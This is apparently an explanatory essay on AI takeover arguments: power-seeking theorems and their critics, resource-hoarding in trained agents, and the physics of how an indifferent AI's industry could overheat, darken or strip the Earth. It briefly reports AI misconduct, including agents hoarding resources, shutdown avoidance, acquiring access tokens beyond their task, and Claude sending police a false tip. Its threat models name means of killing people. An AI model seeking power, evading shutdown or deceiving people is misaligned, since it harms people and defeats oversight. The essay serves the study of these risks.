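V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because the agent is already there and can't influence it. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. E is an average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front rescales the total to a typical reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of being shut down is 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of standing in the room with two spots is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

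"Power" here means the ability to reach many different outcomes, and an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anybody. The theorems in the 2019 paper concern agents that act optimally, and the paper makes no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. In his dissertation, Turner extended the results to many other ways of making decisions, so they don't depend on perfect optimization. He also found that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible goals that lead to seeking it.

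### From theorems to behavior

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. These are that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The theorems support the first claim, but an argument for catastrophe needs the third. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it.

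Thorstad also shows that the result is easy to change by redrawing the model. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. It might spend its time there counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either developers can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do. The second is much more plausible, since a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is about as good as another. The count is then also a poor guide to whether the agent would accept being shut down.

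Thorstad's remaining objection is that training doesn't assign an AI's values at random, as the shuffling does. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would make him a robber. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence named Sia are random. He lets Sia care about anything, including how an outcome comes about. If she has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When she has more options, or a series of choices, he finds that she tends to leave less to chance, to keep her desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek resources or to survive, so he doesn't get the result that Bostrom expects.

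An option that leaves more choices for later can even be less safe. Suppose Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette. Gallow adds that a tendency can be real and still matter little. Asked for a number between one and a billion, people are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

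Gallow's result is a good reply to anyone who assumes we know nothing about an AI's goals and concludes that it would probably kill everyone. It is a weaker reply to premise 1 when a company has trained the AI to prove theorems or make money. Gallow models an AI with random desires about every detail of how the world might go, with no pattern among them. An AI trained on useful work would probably have more orderly goals, and extra computers and energy would help with many of those. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power helps with most goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The ranking is easier when one option is control of the whole planet.

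### Evidence from trained systems

Some small AI systems have learned to gather resources for their own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped as fast as it could in new places until it had cleared the forest. Nobody told either agent to do this. Their goals seemed to have sensible limits during training but turned out to be unlimited.

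Thorstad doubts that language models would make such mistakes, because their training covers nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave good moral reasons. Turner had already answered this kind of argument in his dissertation, where he pointed out that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. Claude, for example, sent the police a false tip about a homicide, though it could presumably have explained why nobody should do that.

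In the 2026 incidents, AI agents acquired things that nobody had offered them, such as an access token or the support of a second agent, but each step served a particular task. The extinction argument depends on an AI continuing to acquire things long after an ordinary task would be over, which these incidents don't show.

*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal agents with symmetric rewards, small grid worlds, and agents that have learned one of the goals compatible with their training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally in 2023 that agents of the last kind are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. It is still an open question whether the most advanced AI systems treat shutdown as something to avoid. Turner has since argued that trained AIs don't generally aim at reward, which weakens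 the link between his theorems and the systems that companies build.

### Which premises people dispute

People who disagree about whether AI will cause extinction usually agree that extinction would be bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures, questions that mostly bear on how likely a takeover is.

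Among people who assume the takeover for the sake of argument, premises 3 and 4 are the least controversial. Christiano rejects much of Soares's reasoning, but he agrees that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, mainly through the byproducts of its industry. How soon that would happen depends on physics and engineering.

Premise 1 is more controversial. Gallow and Thorstad are right that the theorems don't establish it, and there is little evidence from trained systems. But their objections apply mainly to AIs in general. They are weaker for an AI that has just taken over the world, because it probably did so in order to use the world for something.

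Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 5. Soares and Christiano can agree about everything a completely indifferent AI would do and still disagree about whether people would survive, because even a very slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them.

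## Heat, air and raw materials: what rapid AI industry would do to Earth

An AI that controlled the world could overheat the Earth just by running machines. The energy they use ends up as heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it to space.

### The Earth's energy balance

The Earth settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it receives. Averaged over day and night and over the whole surface, it absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter (W/m²). If machines release a further H watts per square meter, then

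240 + H = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) at which the planet radiates, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a planet that gets 1% hotter radiates about 4% more.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. Spread over the whole planet, that is 0.04 W/m². *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure for today. With waste heat (H) this small, the Earth's temperature as seen from space (T) is 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer.

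If energy use rose a thousandfold, H would become 39, the total would become 279, and T would rise to 265 kelvins, about 10 degrees of warming. The real figure would be higher, because warm air holds more water vapor, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 W/m² and eventually warms the surface by about 3 degrees once these feedbacks have acted. The 39 W/m² from energy use is about ten times as much, which on the same scale would mean 30 degrees of warming and an average surface temperature of 45 °C. Scientists worked out this rule for present conditions, so it may not hold for so much heat, but it suggests that the simple equation underestimates the warming.

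The ocean wouldn't delay this for long, because 39 W/m² would at first warm its top hundred meters by a degree roughly every three months.

### The runaway greenhouse

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains that a planet with oceans can radiate heat to space only up to a maximum rate. As the planet warms, seawater evaporates until the air holds so much vapor that heat from the ground can no longer escape directly, and only the upper atmosphere radiates to space. Further warming adds vapor below that layer but doesn't change the layer's temperature, so the heat leaving the planet stops increasing. If the planet receives heat faster than this maximum, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,400 kelvins, hot enough to glow at wavelengths that water vapor lets through.

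Estimates of the maximum are close to the 279 W/m² that a thousandfold rise would produce. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) puts it at 282 W/m² for air saturated with vapor. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites two other models that give 276 and 293, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives 280 to 310.

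Most of these figures come from models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. Leconte and colleagues also built a three-dimensional model, in which dry air sinks over the subtropics and lets more heat escape. In that model, the runaway starts when average incoming sunlight reaches 375 W/m², compared with 341 W/m² today. Since the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, it would absorb about 24 of the extra 34 W/m², not counting the additional sunlight absorbed as melting ice darkens the surface. Machines releasing 39 W/m² of heat would exceed that. The comparison is rough, because factories wouldn't be spread over the globe the way sunlight is, and Goldblatt and Watson warn that scientists poorly understand clouds in hot, steamy air.

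The disagreement between the models matters little if industry is growing fast. Energy use would have to grow about 900-fold to pass the lowest of the single-column limits and about 1,800-fold to pass the highest. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass the highest limit about a year after the lowest.

Goldblatt and Watson think people probably couldn't cause a full runaway greenhouse effect by adding carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter for a given amount of incoming energy, but unlike machines that release new heat, it doesn't add to the energy the planet has to radiate away.

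Even in a runaway greenhouse effect, the oceans would take thousands of years to evaporate. Heating and evaporating all the seawater takes nearly 4 × 10²⁷ joules, which an industry a thousand times the size of today's would release in about 6,000 years. People would die much sooner, because sweat no longer cools the body in fully humid air at 35 °C, and even a healthy person can't survive outdoors in those conditions for more than several hours.

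### How fast industry could grow

If industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Human energy use grows much more slowly, but Balbi and Lingam found that even growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, reports a more alarming calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith. They apply the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15% a year, and find that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years, after energy use had grown 22,000-fold. They seem to assume that *all* human energy use grows at this rate, because AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and 22,000 times that amount would warm the planet by only about half a degree before feedbacks. Starting from AI's electricity use alone would add about 40 years.

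An AI with robots could expand industry much faster than 15% a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, all output goes into building more factories, and production methods stay as they were in 2017. Under these assumptions, the economy's physical output doubles about once a year. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no one to staff the new factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they make. Robots would remove that limit, and a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

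Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds several corrections. With free labor and factories running around the clock, as in wartime, output doubles every 10 months. Accounting for the cost of robots and computers, poorer ores and construction time lengthens this to 1.2 years. If people also consume a realistic share of the output, the doubling time becomes 2.2 years. An AI that gave no weight to people would have no reason to set that share aside, so 1.2 years is the better figure for this case.

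The first doublings would be slower, because the world has few robots and few machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two.

| Growth in energy use | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | about 700 years |
| 15% a year | almost 50 years |
| Doubling every 2.2 years | 22 years |
| Binder's slow start, then doubling every 1.2 years | about 16 years |
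| Doubling every year | 10 years |

There are good reasons to doubt the faster rows. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Grilo thinks that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI says that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be to build particular technologies, even with a vast number of AI workers. Epoch AI also considers it weak evidence about factories that fruit flies can double in days, a comparison people sometimes make. The tables also lump many products together. If one machine, such as the kind that prints computer chips, were very slow to copy, it could hold up everything else.

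A violent takeover would slow industrial growth further. Binder expects more people to work in factories during the first years of the boom, because robots will still be scarce. An AI that had killed most people, or wrecked the power grid while winning control, would start from a smaller base. But exponential growth would make up the difference quickly. Recovering from the loss of nine-tenths of the world's industry would take between three and four doublings.

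### Solar panels, fusion and covered land

How much a given amount of power heats the Earth depends on its source. A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion, fission and burning coal release energy that was stored in atoms or underground, and satellites that beam power down bring in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth. Power from these other sources adds to H in full. Balbi and Lingam also draw this distinction.

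Fuel wouldn't run out soon. The heavy hydrogen in seawater could supply a thousand times today's energy use for more than 20 million years, if the AI could build fusion reactors that burned it completely.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is nearly right for small amounts, but solar panels are darker than most of the land they would cover. Covering all land with them might add about 5 W/m² of heating averaged over the Earth, a larger effect than that of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

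Binder thinks solar power could also grow fastest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* he designs a panel that is little more than a plastic film, weighing 100 grams per square meter. Robots would unroll it over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The panel would last only a year, but within about ten days the whole system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, would generate as much energy as was used to make it. Allowing for factories and delays, he finds the system could double every ten days to a month. He rejects fission and fusion for very rapid growth because large plants take too long to build.

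This weakens the case that waste heat would kill people first, since the power source that can grow fastest also heats the planet least. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would deliver 6 petawatts, about 300 times what humanity uses now. To reach a thousandfold increase, an AI would have to cover the sea as well, or use fusion or power from space.

But people would be starving before panels covered all the land. Crops occupy only about a tenth of it, and an AI would probably start with deserts, which are sunnier, but if the covered area doubled every month, panels would spread from an eighth of the land to all of it in three months. Shortages of raw materials might stop the AI before it got that far. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, and tin would become a problem at about 1 petawatt, when panels covered a sixth of the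 land. Binder expects the AI could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without cesium.

The same energy could support a very rich human society. In a conversation with Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates that harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give every person a million watts, enough to run 10,000 human-sized robots. He thinks this is close to the most energy that anyone could sustainably use on Earth. People who controlled that industry would presumably keep some farmland, but an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to.

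### Oxygen and poisons

Oxygen corrodes metal and lets things burn, so an AI might prefer an atmosphere without it. People at sea level would be in serious danger once about half of it was gone. Ordinary industry wouldn't remove nearly that much. Binder counts at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in the world's coal, oil and gas, and burning all of it would use up less than 2% of the oxygen in the air. Rust wouldn't use up much either, because iron ore is mostly iron already combined with oxygen, and rusting only replaces the oxygen that smelting removed.

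An AI would therefore have to remove the oxygen on purpose. Separating a kilogram of it from air takes about 0.2 kilowatt-hours in a modern plant. An industry a thousand times the size of today's could separate all of it in about a year and a half if it did nothing else. The AI would then have to store the oxygen, which as a liquid would cover the planet two meters deep. Some data centers already lower the oxygen level in their rooms to prevent fires. Painting machines or sealing them in nitrogen would be a far easier way to protect them than removing oxygen from the whole atmosphere, so suffocation is one of the less plausible ways for AI industry to kill everyone.

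Pollution is more plausible, especially from coal. If all the carbon in Binder's table went into the air and stayed there, the concentration of carbon dioxide would rise to about nine times its present level. That is roughly three doublings, or 10 degrees of warming. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but coal and gas could last much longer. People might choose not to burn them because of the climate, but an AI that didn't care about people would hold back only if the warming interfered with its own plans.

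Metals would build up more slowly. Binder's panels contain lead, and a set that covered all the land would need 361 million tonnes. If the film crumbled after its year of service and nobody collected it, it would leave 2.4 grams of lead on every square meter, about as much as the top ten centimeters of ordinary soil already contain. The soil would become dangerous only if this happened year after year. The AI would also have its own reason to recycle the lead, because known reserves hold only 95 million tonnes.

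### Burning the biosphere and dismantling the planet

Burning the biosphere for fuel would release only about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a day. It would use up about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air, so any survivors could still breathe, but they would have nothing to eat.

Self-copying robots too small to see might instead consume the biosphere, turning plants and animals into more of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) assumes that the chemistry takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram and finds that waste heat is one limit on its speed. Living things contain roughly a trillion tonnes of dry matter. Converting all of it in a year would release about 7 W/m², which is serious but not immediately fatal. Converting it in a week would release about 350 W/m², more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Freitas had used the same kind of energy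 balance in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) to estimate the maximum total mass of tiny robots that could work on Earth at once.

The most extreme possibility is that an AI takes the whole planet apart. To do so it must lift every piece of the Earth away against the gravity of the rest. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, this takes

U = 3GM² ÷ 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. The result for the Earth is 2.2 × 10³² joules. The true figure is closer to 2.5 × 10³², because the Earth's dense core makes it harder to pull apart. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the job would take about a week of its entire output. With only the sunlight that strikes the Earth, it would take more than 40 million years. An AI would have to build a Dyson swarm before it could dismantle the Earth in any reasonable time.

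A week is also much too short in practice, because some of the energy would turn into heat. If only 1% did, and the AI kept the surface below 1,000 kelvins so that its equipment didn't melt, the work would take more than 2,000 years without extra radiators.

The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked through the physics of disassembling a planet as part of a plan for colonizing the universe. Epoch AI calls their work a striking example of exploratory engineering, the search for detailed and plausible ways to build a future technology. They used Mercury, which is uninhabited and would take less than a hundredth as much energy to disassemble as the Earth. An AI might still disassemble the Earth later, but by then it would have had plenty of time to kill everyone in other ways.

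### Landry's argument

The systems theorist Forrest Landry argues that machines would make the Earth uninhabitable even if their makers had given them good goals. The post series *Substrate Needs Convergence* applies his theory to any set of machines that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. Machines affect their surroundings in countless ways, and no control system can detect and correct all of them. Effects that happen to help the machines last longer or make more copies become more common over time, much as useful traits spread among animals. *The convergent dynamic we missed* adds that the conditions machines need are toxic to people. For example, making chips requires extreme heat and harsh chemicals, and many chips run best in the cold. Over enough time, the machines would turn the planet into a place that suits them.

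If Landry is right, an AI's concern for people offers no lasting protection, because selection would gradually remove it. Critics reply that he has shown at most that preventing this would be difficult, not that it is impossible, as he concludes. They also argue that an AI could decide to include living things in the world it builds. Machines need special conditions where they operate, but that need not be the whole Earth. A chip factory, for example, keeps its furnaces at 1,000 °C while people next door work at room temperature.

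The comparison with evolution is also flawed, because living things evolve through copying errors, while a computer can check a copy against the original and correct it. Landry's defenders answer that the errors that matter are in the machines' effects on the world, where there is no original to check against. This answer is reasonable for a planet full of competing machines, but weaker for a single superintelligence that watches for such errors and can stop them.

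*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, which summarizes Landry's work for a general reader, also claims that the more two agents' metabolisms differ, the more their interests diverge. This is harder to accept, because ecologists usually find that species compete hardest when they need the same things. People compete more with wolves, which eat the same deer and sheep, than with the microbes in deep-sea vents. An AI that thrived in a cold vacuum might have less reason to fight over the Earth than one that needed farmland.

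### The ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario

At the end of the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI boils the oceans as coolant, puts the hydrogen in stars to uses it prefers and builds minds the size of stars. It may also meet aliens hundreds of millions of years from now. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list the technologies they drew on, including artificial versions of the structures that make proteins in cells, botulinum toxin (possibly delivered by very small drones) and quantum computers.

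Boiling the oceans would be a side effect, unlike the toxin, which would be a way of getting rid of people. Water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, so an AI that produced heat faster than the Earth could radiate it might use the oceans to absorb the excess. It could do this only once, because the steam would stay in the atmosphere. To boil the oceans within a year, it would need about six million times as much power as humanity uses today, or between 22 and 23 doublings.

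Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the ending this way because it is their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible," and because they wanted readers to understand how much is at stake. They say nobody can predict exactly which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but they think it is easier to predict that it would get close to the limits of physics. They add that it doesn't really matter how close it gets.

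They are right about that as far as human survival on Earth is concerned, because an industry far below the physical limits could still overheat the planet or cover its farmland. But physics also permits many futures in which the oceans remain. The ending shows what an AI could do if it kept expanding, but can't establish that an AI would want to keep expanding.

### Why not build in space?

An AI that wants to grow will eventually need to leave the Earth. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does. Heat gives the AI another reason to leave, since ordinary silicon chips stop working reliably not far above the boiling point of water. Ruining the Earth for such a tiny share of the available resources might seem pointless.

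The usual reply is that the AI would industrialize the Earth first because the mines, factories, power lines and robots it starts with are all here. It needs them to build the first rockets and the first factories in space. The larger this industry grows, the more it can launch.

Any single machine would also find it harder to shed heat in space, even though space has far more room for waste heat. Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator. A data center on Earth can be cooled by a river or the wind, but one in orbit can only radiate its heat away. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 900 watts per square meter from its two sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometer of panels. An AI would probably fill the convenient places on Earth before it built radiators that large in orbit.

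The reply holds for the early years but weakens as industry grows. Lifting a kilogram into low orbit takes, in principle, a little over 30 megajoules, less than half the energy needed to produce a kilogram of aluminum. Real rockets use far more, but a superintelligence might find a more efficient way to reach orbit. Once factories in space could copy themselves, the AI would no longer depend on the Earth, and that might happen before the tenth doubling. An AI that gave no weight to people would still use up the Earth, even though doing so would then gain it only a head start.

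Moving AI industry into space wouldn't necessarily save anyone, because a Dyson swarm that captured most of the Sun's light could leave the Earth in the dark.

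## Why an AI might cool the planet

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests that an AI might cool our environment "close to absolute zero for efficient computing." Machines give off heat, so an AI that filled the Earth with them would have to cool it deliberately. It might do so because the least energy a computer can use falls with the temperature of its surroundings.

### The Landauer limit

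A bit of memory holds a 0 or a 1. When a computer erases the bit by setting it to 0, whatever it held before, only one possibility is left. The bit's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

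Q ≥ kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. At 300 kelvins (27 °C), erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvins, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum is a hundredth of that.

Ordinary chips erase bits all the time, even when nobody deletes anything. If a circuit adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, the inputs can't be recovered, because 1 + 4 also gives 5.

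Today's chips use far more energy than the limit requires. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) and *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) both put the energy of a single switch at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the limit at room temperature. For a complete operation, one piece of arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). If the operation erases between 16 and 64 bits, as the *Scenarios* paper's formula implies, the chip uses roughly one to three million times the minimum.

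Cooling does little to reduce most of this excess. Much of a chip's energy goes into charging the wires between its transistors, and the amount needed depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. Cooling helps indirectly, because cold transistors leak less current and can work at a lower voltage. Ho and colleagues think that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient before reaching their own limit, at which they would still use around 10,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

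Working slowly isn't enough to close the gap either. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment that used equipment able to count single electrons to study the type of memory found in most computers. Because of how the memory cells are built, erasing them took more energy than the Landauer limit even when the researchers did it extremely slowly.

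A tenfold drop in temperature could therefore cut an AI's energy use by nine-tenths only if the AI had a new kind of computer, which a superintelligence might well invent.

### Why a refrigerator doesn't help

It would seem easier to put the computers in a freezer than to cool a planet. But a freezer has to push the heat out into a warmer room, and that takes energy too. Moving heat Q from a cold temperature T_c to a warm one T_h takes at least Q × (T_h/T_c − 1) of work. If the computer is at 3 kelvins and the room at 300, the refrigerator uses 99 joules for every joule of heat that the computer gives off. The total for each erased bit is

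kT_c ln 2 × T_h/T_c = kT_h ln 2

The cold temperature cancels out, so the AI uses as much energy as if it had left the computer in the warm room. A real refrigerator wastes some energy, so with one the AI would use more.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that the most efficient way to cool a computer is to connect it to the coldest place naturally available. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that cooling need not waste energy, because an engine can recover the energy spent on chilling a block when the block warms up again. That is true of chilling the computer once, but each time the computer erases information it gives off more heat, which has to go somewhere. If everything nearby is at 300 kelvins, the AI must spend as much energy on each erasure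 as it would if the computer were also at 300 kelvins.

The surroundings themselves must therefore be cold. Some craters near the Moon's poles never get sunlight and stay at around 30 kelvins, and a sunshield keeps the mirrors of the James Webb Space Telescope at 40 or 50 kelvins without a refrigerator. An AI with rockets could put its computers in places like these and leave the Earth's climate alone. It would have a reason to cool the Earth only if it wanted to use the enormous amount of material and machinery already here.

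### The Earth without sunlight

To cool the Earth that far, an AI would have to block the sunlight. It could place a shade 1.5 million kilometers toward the Sun, where an object can keep pace with the Earth in its orbit. By a rough calculation, a shade that kept the whole planet dark would be 26,500 kilometers across, about twice as wide as the Earth. If it were as light as the plastic solar film that Binder designed, it would weigh about 55 billion tonnes. Lifting it from the Earth would take, in principle, a little over five years' worth of humanity's present energy use.

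The planet wouldn't cool all the way to the temperature of space, because heat leaks out from its interior. Abbot and Switzer (2011), in *The Steppenwolf*, a study of planets that drift between the stars, put this heat at 0.087 watts per square meter. The surface stops cooling when it radiates exactly that much:

0.087 = σT⁴

This gives a temperature of about 35 kelvins, or −238 °C. By then the air would have frozen into a layer about ten meters thick.

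In *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, Marotzke and Botzet (2007) simulated the first years of such a freeze by cutting sunlight to a ten-thousandth of its normal strength. Within about five years, the average temperature over nearly all land was −20 °C or colder. The tropical ocean mostly stayed above freezing until about the tenth year, and ice covered all the seas by the fifteenth. Land temperatures then fell below −100 °C almost everywhere.

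Popular accounts describe a much faster freeze. Dave Stevenson, a planetary scientist at Caltech, wrote that the surface would fall below the freezing point of seawater within about a week and reach −73 °C in about a year. The simulation is more believable for the early years because it includes the heat stored in the oceans. In the simulation, the oceans at first lost heat at almost 100 petawatts, about four-fifths of the rate at which the Earth now absorbs sunlight.

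The sources also disagree about how long the deep sea would stay liquid. Stevenson expects its deepest water to freeze after 1,000 years, while PopSci's *If The Sun Went Out, How Long Would Life On Earth Survive?* says the ice would insulate the water below for hundreds of thousands of years. PopSci's estimate is closer. A simple calculation of how fast heat passes through ice suggests that the layer would be about 450 meters thick after 1,000 years and that an ocean of average depth would take roughly 100,000 years to freeze to the bottom.

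Heat stored in rock and water would also keep the surface well above 35 kelvins for a long time. By the same kind of estimate, the surface would be near 100 kelvins after a century and near 80 after a thousand years. Crops would fail in the first season, but the energy needed to erase a bit would take about a century to fall by two-thirds.

Much less shade could be enough to cover the planet in ice. Ice reflects sunlight, so when it spreads, the Earth absorbs less heat and more ice forms. Past a certain point, this continues until the ice reaches the equator. Obase, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, found that cutting sunlight by 6% froze every ocean in their climate model after about 1,330 years, and that a 9% cut took 430 years. With a 4% cut, the oceans had not all frozen after 2,000 years. Their model freezes more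 easily than most. Voigt and Marotzke (2009), in *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, put the tipping point at a cut between 6% and 9%, and in other models it takes a cut of 8% to 10.5%. Obase and colleagues also used the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level. The extra carbon dioxide in today's air traps about as much heat as 1% more sunlight would bring.

The Earth can stay frozen even after the shade is gone. When Marotzke and Botzet restored full sunlight in their simulation after the oceans had frozen over, the ice remained because the Earth now reflected most of the light. But when they restored it in year 12, with a third of the ocean still free of ice, nearly all the ice melted within 25 years.

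But a frozen Earth like this would be of little use to an AI. It would still absorb enough sunlight to stay at very roughly 200 kelvins, so erasing a bit would take only about 30% less energy than it does now. An AI that wanted efficient computers would have to block nearly all the light.

### Speed against efficiency

A colder computer needs less energy to erase each bit, but it also radiates heat more slowly. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square meter. Dividing that by kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, gives the number of bits each square meter can erase per second, which grows as T³. The table gives these figures for an ideal computer radiating into empty space.

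| Temperature | Least energy per erased bit | Heat radiated per square meter | Bits erased per second per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvins | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 460 watts | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 100 kelvins | 9.6 × 10⁻²² joules | 5.7 watts | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 30 kelvins | 2.9 × 10⁻²² joules | 0.046 watts | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 kelvins | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules | 0.0000046 watts | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Suppose an AI has enough fuel to run its computers for one year at 300 kelvins. At 30 kelvins, it could erase ten times as many bits with the same fuel, but doing so would take 10,000 years. Cooling therefore makes sense for an AI that is short of energy and has plenty of time. An AI that is short of time, such as Soares's, which is racing to reach distant galaxies, should instead run its machines as hot as they can tolerate and build more power plants.

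The Earth's internal heat makes the planet even worse as a cold computer. At 35 kelvins, the surface could radiate only the 44 trillion watts rising from the interior, leaving no capacity to shed heat from computing. At 50 kelvins, the planet could also shed about 140 trillion watts from machines, seven times what humanity uses now. At 300 kelvins, the AI could erase nearly 300 times as many bits per second as at 50 kelvins.

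An AI in a hurry might still block the sunlight, but to make room for the heat from its own machines. The Earth absorbs 240 watts per square meter from the Sun and has to radiate it away. Without sunlight, machines could release that much heat instead, and the average temperature would stay about the same. That would be enough for an industry using some 6,000 times as much energy as humanity does today, if it ran on fusion or on power beamed down from space. The average temperature would be bearable for people, but plants would not grow without sunlight.

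### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg and colleagues extended the argument for computing in the cold to explain why we see no aliens. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins, and it cools as the universe expands. After 1.4 trillion years it will level off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. At that temperature, the energy needed to erase one bit today could in principle erase 10³⁰. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore collect raw materials and then lie dormant until the universe was colder. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

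The figure of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum. At that final temperature, a civilization the size of a cluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. The authors think 10⁻⁸ kelvins is more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects would cause errors no matter how cold the universe became. The universe will reach 10⁻⁸ kelvins in about 270 billion years.

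They also calculated that the total number of erasures from a fixed stock of energy rises as the fourth root of the time taken to use it. An AI that made its fuel last 16 times as long would get twice as much computing from it.

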